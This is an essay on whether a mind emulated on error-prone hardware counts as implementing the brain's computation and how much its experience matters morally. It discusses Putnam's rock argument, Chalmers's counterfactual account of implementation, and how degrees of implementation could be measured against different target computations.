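# Implementing a mind on unreliable components: degrees of implementation, counterfactuals and moral weight

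## Minds, computations and parts that fail

An emulated mind is a hypothetical mind that would exist because a computer carries out the same computation as a brain. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes one way to create such a mind, by scanning a brain and loading the result into a computer. But a computer's physical parts sometimes give the wrong output. If they fail often, it is not obvious whether the mind exists fully, partly or not at all, or how much its pain or pleasure should count. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) works through this problem using logic gates that follow their rule only most of the time.

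### Computationalism

Computationalism is the view that running the right computation is enough for having a mind or an experience. Many writers call it computational functionalism, which the neuroscientist Seth defines in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* as the view that computations of some kind are sufficient for consciousness.

Functionalism is the broader view that a mental state is a pain because of its role. That role consists of what causes the state, what it causes, and how it interacts with beliefs, desires and other states. The material doesn't matter. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) compares the mind with a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computationalists add that the roles that matter for the mind are computational. Not every functionalist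 agrees. Some might think that pain has to affect hormones and the regulation of a body, and that no amount of data processing could replace those effects.

Chandaria and colleagues also divide the case for computationalism into separate claims, each of which a critic could attack. The first is that a computer can, in principle, compute whatever the brain does that matters. The second is that people could physically build a machine that does this with practicable resources. The third is that running the computation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on. Unreliable hardware is a problem for the third claim in particular, because a correct program can run on parts that fail to carry it out.

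Many people reject computationalism. Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies fourteen prominent objections to computationalism or to the possibility of conscious digital machines.

It also has plenty of support. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers's (2023) survey of academic philosophers, 33.0% accepted or leaned toward functionalism about consciousness, the largest share for any theory listed. Dualism came next, at 22.0%. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gave a median probability of 90% that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. That claim differs slightly from computationalism because, as Campero and colleagues point out, a person could think that some digital hardware would be conscious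 for reasons unrelated to the computation.

The question about faulty hardware arises only if computationalism is true. If experience needs living tissue, an emulation contains no pain, however reliable its hardware. If computationalism is true, it remains open how reliably a machine has to run the computation, because the view by itself sets no standard. Bostrom assumes only a weak version, in which a powerful enough digital computer running a suitable and very complex program would in fact have experiences. He does not need this to hold in every conceivable world.

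### States, rules and runs

A computation here is a set of states together with rules for moving between them. The simplest kind is a finite-state automaton. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) specifies such an automaton by listing its internal states, its possible inputs and outputs, and its rules. For each combination of state and input, a rule gives the next state and the output. A step from a state and input to the next state is called a state transition.

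In a small invented example, a machine has three states, A, B and C, and takes an input of 0 or 1 at each step. The example leaves out the machine's outputs.

| Present state | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | B |
| B | B | C |
| C | C | A |

The machine counts incoming 1s and starts again after every third. Its computation is its rule table, which has six entries.

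A run is the sequence of states that a system actually passes through on one occasion. If the machine starts in A and receives the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, it goes to B, then C, stays in C, and returns to A. This run uses four of the six rules. It does not use the rules for an input of 0 in state A or state B, because the machine never received a 0 in either state.

A second machine could have a bad connection that sends it to C when it receives 0 in state A, making one rule in its table wrong. If it starts in A and receives 1, 1, 0, 1, it still passes through the same states as the sound machine, so an observer who saw only that run couldn't tell them apart. Campero and colleagues argue similarly that a device that outputs 9 for 3 × 3 has multiplied only if it would also have given the right product for other inputs. Chalmers builds this requirement into his definition of implementation. A physical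 system implements, or really carries out, an abstract computation only if the system's causes and effects mirror the whole table, including the rules that never came up.

A machine's computation can be defined by its rule table, which covers everything it would do, or only by what it actually does in a given run. The choice hardly matters for an adding machine, but it might matter a great deal for a mind. If experience depends on the rule table, two machines could do exactly the same thing for an hour and still feel different things, because they would have acted differently in other circumstances. If experience depends only on the run, their experiences could not differ in this way, but it is harder to explain why a lucky sequence of accidents should not have a mind too.

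### How a part can fail

Nobody could write out the rule table of a brain emulation entry by entry. Engineers implement large tables by wiring together small parts that each have a small table. One of the most common parts is the AND gate, which has two inputs and should output 1 if both are 1, and 0 otherwise.

Bostrom describes an AND gate that gives the correct output with probability 0.99, whatever its inputs. The correct output is 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The gate's error rate, the probability of a wrong output, is 0.01.

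What is "required" depends on the target computation, which is the computation someone uses to judge whether a system's steps are right or wrong. A gate is right or wrong only relative to that computation. Campero and colleagues describe a circuit that works as an AND gate if 5 volts stands for 1, and as an OR gate if 5 volts stands for 0. Similarly, an engineer who wanted a gate with a built-in 1% chance of an unexpected output would find no fault with Bostrom's gate.

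Errors accumulate quickly over a long computation. If each gate has a one in a hundred chance of error, and gates err independently of one another, the chance that *N* operations all come out right is 0.99 to the power *N*. That is about 37% for 100 operations and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000, and an emulated brain would need enormously more operations than that. Even with an error rate of one in a billion, a computation of a trillion operations would contain about a thousand errors on average. So a computer built from unreliable parts will normally depart completely from the target computation, as Bostrom says. He is interested in the rare error-free run, in which every unreliable component happens to give the right output.

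Parts fail in different ways, and the differences will matter. Some faults are permanent. For example, an AND gate might jam so that it always outputs 0. It still gives the right output for three of the four possible pairs of inputs, and is wrong only when both inputs are 1. How often it errs depends on how often that happens, and if it never happens during a run, the fault causes no errors. The bad connection in the counting machine was a fault of this kind.

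A gate with random errors gives the right output for any given inputs nearly every time, but occasionally and unpredictably gives the wrong one. Bostrom's 0.99 gate works this way. Unlike the jammed gate, it can fail on any step of any run, so there is a risk of error at each step even in a run that turns out to be error-free.

A component can also produce correct outputs by luck. Bostrom describes one with a reliable core that a chance device sometimes switches off. While the core is off, the output is random and doesn't depend on the inputs. His example gate follows its rule 95% of the time. If a fair coin determines its output the rest of the time, then in 1,000 operations the core will produce about 950 correct outputs, and the coin will produce about 25 correct and 25 wrong ones. A log of the gate's outputs would show about 975 correct answers, but not which of them came from the coin.

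An error rate also doesn't show which sort of gate one has. A gate with a switchable core that is off on two occasions in 100 will be right 99 times in 100, and so will a gate with no core but a built-in tendency to respond correctly with probability 0.99. In the first gate, one in every 99 correct answers doesn't depend on the inputs, whereas in the second, every correct answer comes from the same imperfect tendency. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on how a machine gets from state to state, and not just on which states it reaches, has reason to care about this difference.

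### A mind in pain on faulty hardware

Suppose a laboratory scans the brain of a patient in the middle of a severe migraine. The technicians load the scan into two computers and run ten minutes of the patient's mental life on each. One computer makes almost no errors. The other has gates that give the correct output 99 times in 100, and the technicians know this.

On almost every attempt, the faulty computer departs from the target computation within moments and no longer does what the patient's brain would have done. But suppose the laboratory keeps trying until one run is error-free. In that run, the faulty computer passes through the same sequence of states as the good one, including the states that would lead the emulated patient to say how much it hurts, so the two computers' logs are identical.

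If computationalism is true and the good computer produced ten minutes of migraine, how much pain did the faulty one produce? Someone who looks only at what happened during the run will say it produced just as much. Someone who thinks a real implementation has to be reliable may say it produced none, because the run was a freak sequence that resembled a mind in pain. Bostrom takes a position between these for gates whose unreliability is built in, arguing that the computer produces a fractional quantity of the same experience.

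Philosophers can describe how nearly a system implements a target computation by a degree of implementation, usually a number from 0 to 1. If each gate in a computer is right with probability 0.99, it does not follow that the computer implements the patient's mind to degree 0.99. A thousand such gates will almost never all be right at once, so one could equally argue for a degree close to zero.

The answer matters in practice. If the technicians must run the migraine once more, and pain on the faulty computer counts for less, they have a reason to choose the faulty computer. Bostrom uses a similar case, in which somebody is deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain, to show that no convention about how to use the word "experience" could settle questions about the amount of experience. There is a strong moral objection to making the copy if it adds further painful experience,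 and there seems to be none if it doesn't.

### Four things that may come in degrees

A bystander might sum up the migraine case by calling the faulty computer "partly conscious". The phrase could mean at least four different things.

It could mean that there is no fact of the matter about whether the computer has any experience. Many concepts have borderline cases. Some piles of sand, for example, are neither clearly heaps nor clearly not heaps. Lee illustrates the idea in *The Light & the Room* with a brain that loses one atom at a time until nothing remains. If consciousness has no borderline cases, then at some point removing a single atom ends it, and nature rarely has boundaries that sharp. Still, Lee admits that it is very hard to conceive of a state in which it is neither true nor false that something is being felt.

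Or the bystander might mean what the experience is like, including how intense it feels. Errors in a run could conceivably turn a migraine into something milder or more confused. But in the error-free run, nothing obvious would cause such a difference, because the faulty computer went through all the same states as the good one.

The quantity of experience is how much experience of a given kind exists, as distinct from what it is like. If two people have exactly the same headache, there is twice as much headache in the world as if only one of them had it, but neither headache is more painful. Bostrom proposes that unreliable hardware can produce amounts between zero and one. The migraine on the faulty computer would then feel exactly as bad as one on a reliable computer, but there would be less of it.

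Finally, "partly conscious" may only express doubt about whether a system is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues' model turns assumptions about consciousness into a credence, or degree of belief, that a system is capable of it. For today's large language models, the results ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn against treating this as a measured range. A credence of 0.8 does not mean that a system has four fifths of an experience. The 90% median in *Futures with Digital Minds* is also a credence.

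Lee observes that people often confuse the question whether some beings are more conscious than others with the question whether being conscious at all can be a matter of degree. Mass illustrates the difference, since some things have more of it than others, but everything either has mass or has none. Lee also notes that some people use "borderline consciousness" for coma patients whose condition is merely uncertain. Bostrom considered calling his quantity the "intensity" of an experience but saw that this would mislead, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, while his fractional pains don't feel different from whole ones. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open problem whether pains of the same intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness, a question that makes sense only if intensity and degree of consciousness are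 distinct.

Degree of consciousness may not be the same thing as quantity of experience. *Degrees of Consciousness* argues that most theories of consciousness entail that it comes in degrees, but Lee means that one subject can be more conscious than another. Bostrom models differences in quantity on differences in the number of identical experiences. One could accept Lee's conclusion and still think that experiences come only in whole numbers.

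The problem of unreliable components is mainly about quantity, which is easily confused with uncertainty. Suppose one technician is certain that a faulty computer produced half a migraine's worth of pain, while another thinks it equally likely that it produced a whole migraine or none. Both expect the same amount of pain, so they will make the same decisions if they simply multiply amounts by probabilities. But they disagree about what happened. The second technician could in principle learn something that would move the estimate to a whole migraine or none, whereas the first already believes the true amount is half.

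## What it takes to implement a computation

In the lucky run of the migraine, the faulty computer passed through every state it should have. Whether it carried out the patient's computation depends on what implementation is. On the simplest account, someone pairs the physical states of a system with the states of a computation, and the system implements the computation if its physical states follow one another in the order the computation's rules require.

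Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that, on such an account, every ordinary object, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. If computationalism were also true, the rock would have a mind, so Putnam concluded that computationalism could not be the foundation of a theory of mind. Chalmers developed one of the most influential accounts of implementation partly in answer to this argument.

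### Putnam's rock

Putnam's construction begins with a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. He assumes that the rock's total state, meaning its physical makeup in perfect detail, is never the same twice. Gravity and radiation from outside constantly act on the rock, and some of these influences change steadily, like a clock, so its particles never return to exactly the same arrangement.

He divides the seven minutes into one-minute stretches. State s1 is the set of all total states the rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:01, s2 is the set for the next minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state occurs twice, the seven sets don't overlap.

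Putnam then picks a machine for the rock to implement. It has two states, A and B, takes no input, and always alternates between them. Over seven steps it runs through ABABABA. To get the rock to do the same, he defines a physical state *a* as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and *b* as being in s2, s4 or s6. He lets *a* stand for A and *b* for B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
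|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Physical state | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* | *b* | *a* |
| Machine state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

Each time the rock was in *a*, it went to *b* next, and vice versa. The same argument works for any rock and any machine. For a longer sequence of states, we divide the time into more intervals and label them to match the sequence.

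The same trick would let a rock implement the migraine. If the good computer passes through a trillion states in ten minutes, someone can divide ten minutes of the rock's history into a trillion slices and label each slice with the matching state. The rock would then make no errors, because its labels are copied from the computation. Labelling could also remove the faulty computer's errors. When a gate misfires and puts the computer in the wrong state, one could add that total physical state to the group that stands for the right state. So if an account of implementation counts the rock as running the computation, it leaves no difference between good hardware and bad.

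Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, does not rely on the objection that *a* and *b* are artificial states that group together moments with nothing physical in common. If having a mind is an objective matter, the line between natural and unnatural states would have to be objective too, and he doubts that anyone can draw a suitable one. Such grouping is also normal in real computers. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, points out that one state of an ordinary PC may correspond to many different electrical signals in different components.

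### What the rock would have done

Chalmers thinks the problem is the word "follows". Putnam has shown only that whenever the rock was in *a* during those seven minutes, *b* came next. Logicians call this a material conditional. It would be true even if the rock had never been in *a*, because there would be no case of *a* without *b* coming next. Chalmers instead requires a strong conditional: if the system were in the first state, however it got there, it would go on to the second.

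The transitions the rock did make fail this test because they were not reliable. A rock's surroundings affect its state, and Putnam uses this to show that its total states never recur. In slightly different surroundings, the rock would have entered different total states. Sprevak's examples of such differences are one extra photon, a temperature a trillionth of a degree higher, or a Sun one centimetre further away. Putnam's labels cover only the total states the rock actually passed through, so nothing guarantees that a rock hit by the extra photon would have moved from *a* to *b*.

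Putnam argues that the rock's being in *a* determined its move to *b*, but his argument uses information about what was acting on the rock during the later minute as well as the earlier one. Chalmers replies that the earlier state has to determine the later one without that later information. Predicting where something will be is trivial if one already knows everything that will happen to it on the way.

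Putnam's labelling of the rock also covers only the transitions that happen in one run of the machine. A machine might have the rules A to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. If it starts in A, it will never reach C. The rules for C and D are still part of the machine, but Putnam labels no physical state of the rock as C, let alone one that would lead to D. Chalmers therefore requires that the physical states map onto all the states of the machine, and that a strong conditional hold for every rule, used or unused.

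Putnam had already answered an objection about counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. But he had in mind counterfactuals like "if the rock had not been in *a*, it would not have gone on to *b*". On the usual analysis, such a statement is judged by the situations most similar to the actual one, and Putnam thought similarity was too vague a basis. Chalmers's conditionals don't require a measure of similarity. They resemble a law of nature, which covers every case of a certain kind, however different from the actual one. We would not call it a law of gravity if masses attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today because of some oddity in the surroundings.

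This remains a standard reply to Putnam. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that one isolated trajectory fits many computational descriptions, whereas a real mechanism is an organised space of possible trajectories. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has questioned whether facts about unused possibilities could make any difference to experience, but Chalmers holds that they are part of what a computation is.

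The faulty computer differs from the rock, even though its error-free run was a fluke, like the rock's ABABABA. Each of the computer's gates had a real tendency, 99 times in 100, to do what the target computation required, including for inputs that never arrived, whereas the rock had no tendency to move from *a* to *b*.

### A clock and a dial

Chalmers then shows how little a system needs to meet these demands. He calls any part of a system a "clock" if it reliably goes through a series of different states, whatever happens around it. A "dial" is a part with as many possible states as one likes that stays in whichever one someone sets it to.

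One machine alternates between states A and B if it starts in A, and between C and D if it starts in C. A system with a clock and a dial can implement this machine if we label the system's states as follows, continuing the pattern for as long as the clock runs.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | C | D |

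Suppose the dial is at 1. The system reliably goes through A, B, A, B, because the clock ticks reliably. If someone had set the dial to 2, it would have gone through C, D, C, D, as the rules require. So a strong conditional holds for each of the machine's four rules, including the two that were never used. A bigger machine may need a dial with more settings. No labelled state follows the last tick, a small difficulty that Chalmers removes by letting the clock run for ever.

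Most objects contain something that can serve as a clock and a dial. Chalmers suggests patterns of radioactive decay for the clock and marks on a rock for the dial. He shows that every physical system with both implements every finite-state automaton that takes no input, which is nearly what Putnam had originally claimed. According to Sprevak, philosophers had widely assumed that counterfactual conditions would decisively refute Putnam's argument, and Chalmers had at first presented those conditions as enough on their own to do so.

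The result also bears on unreliable hardware. A clock could tick for a million years without error, and it would still be absurd to say it was in pain because of how someone had labelled its ticks. Reliability alone therefore can't be what a faulty computer lacks, because a clock this reliable lacks far more of what implementing a mind requires.

Chalmers attributes the problem to the type of machine. If a machine has no input and its states have no inner structure, its rules can only describe one or a few sequences of states, each ending in a loop. A clock has this form, but a human life does not, because a person would have responded differently if the world had gone differently. A wind-up toy or a videotape might go through the same sequence of states as a person, but Chalmers does not count it as a thinking system, because it could not have gone through any other sequence.

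Adding inputs makes the machine's path branch, which helps, but less than one might hope. A system that records every input it receives has a different physical state for every possible history of inputs, and we can label each of those states with whatever state the target machine would have reached after that history. If the system also has a dial to cover any states left over, it implements every finite-state automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

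Chalmers compares two devices that answer 0 to every number. The first does no calculation, while the second works out whether the number is prime before answering 0 either way. On this definition, the first device would implement the prime-tester if it had a dial and a way of recording its inputs. If minds depended on implementation in this sense, any two people disposed to behave alike would have to be mentally alike, as long as each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

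### Machines made of parts

In all these examples, a state of the machine is a bare label, such as A. A brain's overall state, by contrast, consists of the states of billions of neurons, each of which responds to some of the others. Chalmers therefore moves to the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), whose state is a list of parts, [S1, S2, …, Sn]. Each part can take a finite number of values and has its own rule, which determines its next value from the present values of all the parts and the present input. In practice, a part often depends on only a few of its neighbours. Inputs and outputs may also be lists.

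A physical system implements a given CSA if it meets these conditions:

- One can divide its internal state into parts [s1, s2, …, sn], each of which corresponds to a distinct physical region of the system.
- There is a mapping that takes the physical states of each part to values of the corresponding part of the CSA, and there are similar mappings for inputs and outputs.
- Take any rule by which the CSA goes from a state [S1, …, Sn] and an input [I1, …, Ik] to a new state [S1′, …, Sn′] and an output [O1, …, Ol]. If the system is in a physical state, and receives a physical input, that map to the old state and the input, this causes it to enter a physical state and produce an output that map to the new state and the output.

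A hypothetical machine with two parts, x and y, is about the smallest that shows what implementing a computation involves. Each part has the value 0 or 1, and at each step the machine receives an input of 0 or 1. It has no outputs. At each step, x takes y's previous value, and y takes the XOR ("exclusive or") of x's previous value and the input, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. These two rules yield eight transitions, one for each combination of x, y and the input.

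| Present x, y | Input | Next x, y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 |

Suppose an engineer builds this machine from two memory cells, the left one for x and the right one for y. If both cells start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the cells go to (0, 1), then (1, 0), then (0, 1). That run uses three of the eight lines. The cells implement the machine only if the other five lines are also true of them. For example, it must be true that if the cells had been at (1, 1) and received a 1, they would have gone to (1, 0).

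The condition about separate regions rules out simpler ways of building it. For example, a single pointer could have four positions, with north standing for 0, 0, east for 0, 1, south for 1, 0 and west for 1, 1, and a mechanism could move it between them as the table requires. We could then say that x is 1 whenever the pointer is at south or west, and y is 1 whenever it is at east or west, and every line of the table would be true. But x and y would be two ways of describing one pointer, with no left part acting on a right part. Chalmers proves that without some condition that keeps the parts independent, anything that implements the corresponding machine with bare labels for states would automatically implement the CSA, so the CSA's extra structure would add no further requirement.

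Keeping records no longer helps much either. If each cell stored only its own past and the inputs, the left cell's next state would not depend on the right cell. But x has to become whatever y was, so the same new state of the left cell would have to stand for 0 if the right cell had been at 0 and for 1 if it had been at 1, which no labelling can do.

A CSA can have this sort of structure without any inputs. Chalmers mentions a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed. In that person's brain, it is still true that if one neuron had been in a different state, others would have responded differently. An emulated patient who had a migraine for ten minutes, with no contact with the outside world, would be in a similar situation.

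The conditions are more demanding for larger machines. The two-part machine has eight transitions, each leading to one of four states, so a randomly chosen set of transitions would match it about once in 65,000 tries. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 parts, each with 10 possible values. It has 10^1000 possible states, and so at least 10^1000 constraints, each of which picks out one next state from at least 10^1000. The chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy them all is less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

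This figure is for one labelling, and a sceptic could try a great many others. Chalmers grants that nobody can prove that a wall does not implement the CSA, since each proton might have an infinitely rich inner structure. Still, given the odds, the burden of argument is on the sceptic.

### Where the definition is too loose or too tight

Chalmers points out two faults in this account. One is that it accepts some systems it should exclude. Suppose that at every step each part of a system records the entire previous contents of all the parts, together with the input. Each part then carries enough information for a suitable labelling to give it whatever value the CSA requires next, so the definition counts the system as an implementation. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. No such system could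 exist for long in our universe, but Chalmers thinks it would not be a real implementation even if it could.

He suggests two possible repairs but doesn't work them out. The first requires that the record-keeping, or whatever else underlies a transition, be causally relevant to what the system does. The second requires a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition rather than a huge collection of special cases. This second requirement might also affect some unreliable hardware. In Bostrom's gate with a reliable core that sometimes switches off, most of the correct outputs come from the core and a few from chance, so the gate does not always get from input to output in the same way.

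The condition about separate regions may also exclude too much. Many ordinary computers use virtual memory, which can keep a stored value in different physical places at different times. Read strictly, the condition implies that an emulated brain on such a computer does not implement its CSA, because its neurons have no fixed regions. Chalmers thinks a more flexible test of independence might solve this. Alternatively, one could say that the computer implements, in the strict sense, a more complicated CSA that has the right mathematical relation to the original.

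In *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, Rescorla argues that engineers can stipulate whichever answer suits their purposes in the same case, because the usual models of computation don't settle whether a memory location is physical or virtual. That seems harmless for engineering, but it is harder to accept if a patient's pain depends on the answer.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Chalmers's definition, written in 1993 and first published in 1994, requires that a physical state and input "reliably" cause the next state. The CSA definition in the 1996 paper has only "causes", but the strong conditionals discussed there also require reliability, because a transition must occur in "all (or perhaps most)" of the situations in which the system is in the first state. Chalmers also leaves open whether to set aside extraordinary circumstances in the environment. Neither paper gives an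 error rate above which a system stops implementing a computation, or a method for finding one.

Later philosophers have mostly not filled this gap. Schiller, in *The Swapping Constraint*, takes Chalmers to require "sufficiently reliable" transitions, and gives no threshold either. Sprevak says that the standard probably varies with context and that someone would have to spell it out. Rescorla also requires a system to conform "reliably" to its rules, and stays neutral on how to interpret the conditionals involved. That account makes an exception for internal malfunction, but only for the state in which a system begins.

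The gap does little to weaken the reply to Putnam. A set of states that satisfied 99% of the constraints on the 1,000-part CSA would be almost as incredible a coincidence as one that satisfied all of them. One can therefore relax the requirement a long way without implying that rocks implement the CSA.

Whether faulty hardware implements a computation can depend on whether each transition must occur in all situations or only in most. Suppose the right-hand cell of the two-part machine takes the wrong value one time in 100, at random, whatever the inputs. If a transition must occur in all situations, none of the eight lines is true of the cells, and they don't implement the machine. If most situations are enough, all eight lines are true, and the cells implement the machine as fully as a perfect pair would. Strictly requiring all situations would exclude every computer ever built, since any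 real chip occasionally makes an error. But if "most" means more than half, a cell that is right only 51 times in 100 would qualify.

It is also unclear how to count situations. Suppose a chip works perfectly below 80 degrees and fails above that. Whether it works in most situations depends on how many hot ones we count. Chalmers's conditionals apply to situations no matter how much they differ from the actual one.

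If the conditionals only have to hold in most situations, a machine with many parts can pass or fail depending on whether they are stated for each part or for the whole state. Chalmers allows one to state them part by part when each part depends on only a few others. Suppose a combinatorial-state automaton has 1,000 parts, and each independently takes the right value 99 times in 100. Each part satisfies its own conditional in most situations, but all 1,000 parts hardly ever take the right values together, so the conditional for the whole state almost always fails. The two ways of stating the conditionals are equivalent for perfect hardware, but for noisy hardware one has to choose between them.

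Permanent faults cause a different problem. Suppose the two cells work perfectly except that from 1, 1 with an input of 1 they always go to 0, 0 instead of 1, 0. The run with inputs 1, 0, 0 never includes that step. But one of the eight conditionals is false in every situation, so even a lenient reading of "most" doesn't help. The cells therefore fail to implement the machine because of a step they didn't take, although a pair that errs at random on every line might count as implementing it.

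The stuck cells could instead be said to perfectly implement a different machine, one whose table has 0, 0 in its last line. Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, describes scientists reasoning similarly. When a system makes mistakes at a task, they may conclude that it computes a somewhat different function from the one they first proposed, perhaps one defined for a smaller range of cases. For random errors, the different machine would need probabilistic rules, and Chalmers says that simple changes would extend the definition to such machines. But even if the faulty computer perfectly implements an error-prone variant of the patient's mind, it is still an open question whether running that variant is enough for a migraine.

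The same output can even be right under one labelling and wrong under another. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* describes a device that emits 5 to 10 volts if both its inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 if both are below 2.5, and something between 2.5 and 5 otherwise. The device is an AND gate if 1 means more than 5 volts, and an OR gate if 1 means more than 2.5. Suppose it receives 7 volts and 1 volt and, through some fault, emits 1 volt when it should have emitted 3. The output counts as 0 under both labellings, which is correct for an AND gate, since only one input is 1, but wrong for an OR gate, which should output 1 if at least one input is 1.

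Error rates can still be objective. Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several computations at once, and proposes that minds belong to a system paired with a CSA. Once we specify the pair, the device's error rate is an objective fact. But specifying the pair doesn't settle how often the device may err and still implement the computation. An accountant and a child might reasonably tolerate different error rates in a calculator, but whether an emulated patient is in pain should not depend on how much error anyone will tolerate. Chalmers asked for an objective line between natural and unnatural states for this reason, and the line between reliable and unreliable devices should be objective too.

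No particular error rate looks like the right place to draw a line between implementing a computation and not implementing it. If the line were at one in 1,000, a tiny improvement in a gate could make the difference between no migraine and a full one. Yet the definition is all-or-nothing in form, since either some mapping meets the conditions or none does. Chalmers's wording is a little looser in one place, where he writes that a system with nothing corresponding to some of a machine's rules does not "fully" implement the machine. He does not say whether it partly implements it.

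## Measuring how nearly a noisy system implements a computation

A degree of implementation would replace the yes-or-no answer of Chalmers's definition with a number. Calculating it requires choosing a target computation and a way to score the machine's departures from it, and either choice can change the number a great deal.

The two-cell XOR machine is small enough for us to work out every score exactly. As before, the left cell copies the right one, and the right cell takes the XOR of the left one and the input. Suppose each cell takes the correct value with probability 99%, and that errors are independent of each other and of everything that happened before.

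### One machine, two targets

If both cells are at 0 and the input is 1, the cells should go to (0, 1), but the noisy cells have some chance of going to any of the four states.

| Next x, y | Cells that err | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | Neither | 0.9801 |
| 1, 1 | Left | 0.0099 |
| 0, 0 | Right | 0.0099 |
| 1, 0 | Both | 0.0001 |

These four probabilities could themselves be the rules of a probabilistic automaton, a machine defined by the probability of every possible next state for each state and input. The obvious way to extend Chalmers's definition to such machines is to require that the physical system move between the corresponding physical states with the same probabilities. The noisy cells meet that requirement, so they perfectly implement this automaton, though they implement the deterministic XOR machine only imperfectly.

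Any machine whose errors have stable probabilities perfectly implements the probabilistic automaton with the same transition probabilities. An automaton's transition table can also include permanent faults. But Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the simpler algorithm, without the mistake, might still explain a faulty system better, for example if the larger system around it treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it.

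So a degree of implementation below 1 describes a machine relative to a particular target computation. For every machine of this kind, a different target would give a degree of 1.

### What makes a step an error

Philosophers call computational errors "miscomputation". In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini distinguishes miscomputations that are malfunctions of the system from those that result from mistakes by its designer, programmer or user. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, likewise argue that malfunction is only one type. Piccinini lists five standards by which a result can be wrong: the designer's intentions, the blueprint, what the manufacturer built, the program and the correct way of using the machine. A result can be wrong by one standard and right by another. For example, if a factory wires in an OR gate where the blueprint shows an AND gate, the gate's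 output is wrong relative to the blueprint whenever exactly one input is 1, but correct relative to what the factory built.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that none of these cases is an error of computation. Suppose an AND gate's sensitivity to voltage drifts until the gate behaves as an OR gate. The gate has malfunctioned, but on this view a component follows a rule just by responding as its physical structure determines. The gate still does that, although its structure now embodies a different rule.

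Dewhurst's example is a gate that has switched from one rule to another, but the argument seems to extend to random noise. If a gate's structure gives it a 1% chance of producing the unexpected output, the gate is still behaving according to its structure when it produces that output. If a machine's own structure were the only standard, no output would count as an error and every degree of implementation would be 1.

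The philosopher Tucker, whose view Dewhurst discusses, distinguishes a mechanism's proper function from its actual function. The proper function is what the mechanism is supposed to do, given its designer's intentions or its selection history, and the actual function is what it does. Tucker calls a mismatch between them a miscomputation. Dewhurst prefers to avoid that word but accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually mean by it. A degree of implementation measures the size of a mismatch, so the target computation must be determined by something other than the machine's actual behaviour.

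In engineering, whoever wants the computation done usually sets the target. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026), in *When does a control system compute?*, say that a device computes when its final state represents the result of the desired computation to within some error, ε. The acceptable size of ε depends on the problem, and the desired computation depends on the device's user. In their account, the user can be a person, a bacterium, or the equipment that a controller regulates.

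Letting intentions fix the target works for thermostats, but it would make pain depend on what the builders wanted. Suppose two laboratories build identical computers out of gates that are 99% reliable, and each runs an emulation of the same migraine patient. One laboratory wanted an exact deterministic emulation. The other wanted a noisy one and included the 1% error rate in its specification. If intentions fix the target, the first computer implements its target imperfectly and the second perfectly, although the machines are physically the same. It is hard to believe that one patient has less of a migraine because the laboratories wrote different specifications. Counting the emulated patient as the user doesn't help, because we would already have to know that there was a patient.

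The original brain could supply the target instead. But neurons are noisy too, and *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) describes biological brains as partly stochastic. Suppose a neuron in a certain state fires 70% of the time. If a deterministic target requires it to fire in that state, the patient's own brain misses the target 30% of the time, and anyone who discounts emulated pain for such errors should discount the original pain as well. We can avoid this by making the brain's probabilities the target. But then hardware can be too reliable, since a computer whose emulated neuron always fires in that state departs from the 70% target.

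A migraine also probably doesn't require the exact noise in one patient's brain. If a slight fever raised the 70% probability to 72%, the patient's head would presumably still hurt just as much. The brain's probabilities describe one system in pain, and many of their details may be irrelevant to the pain.

The remaining candidate is whatever computation is sufficient for the experience. This is the most principled choice for a computationalist, but nobody knows which computation that is, and there may be more than one. *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency* (2018), a survey of computing that tolerates errors, has a way of allowing for several. It defines a specification as a set of acceptable pairs of inputs and outputs, so the same input may have several acceptable outputs. A fault counts as an error only if the final output falls outside the specification.

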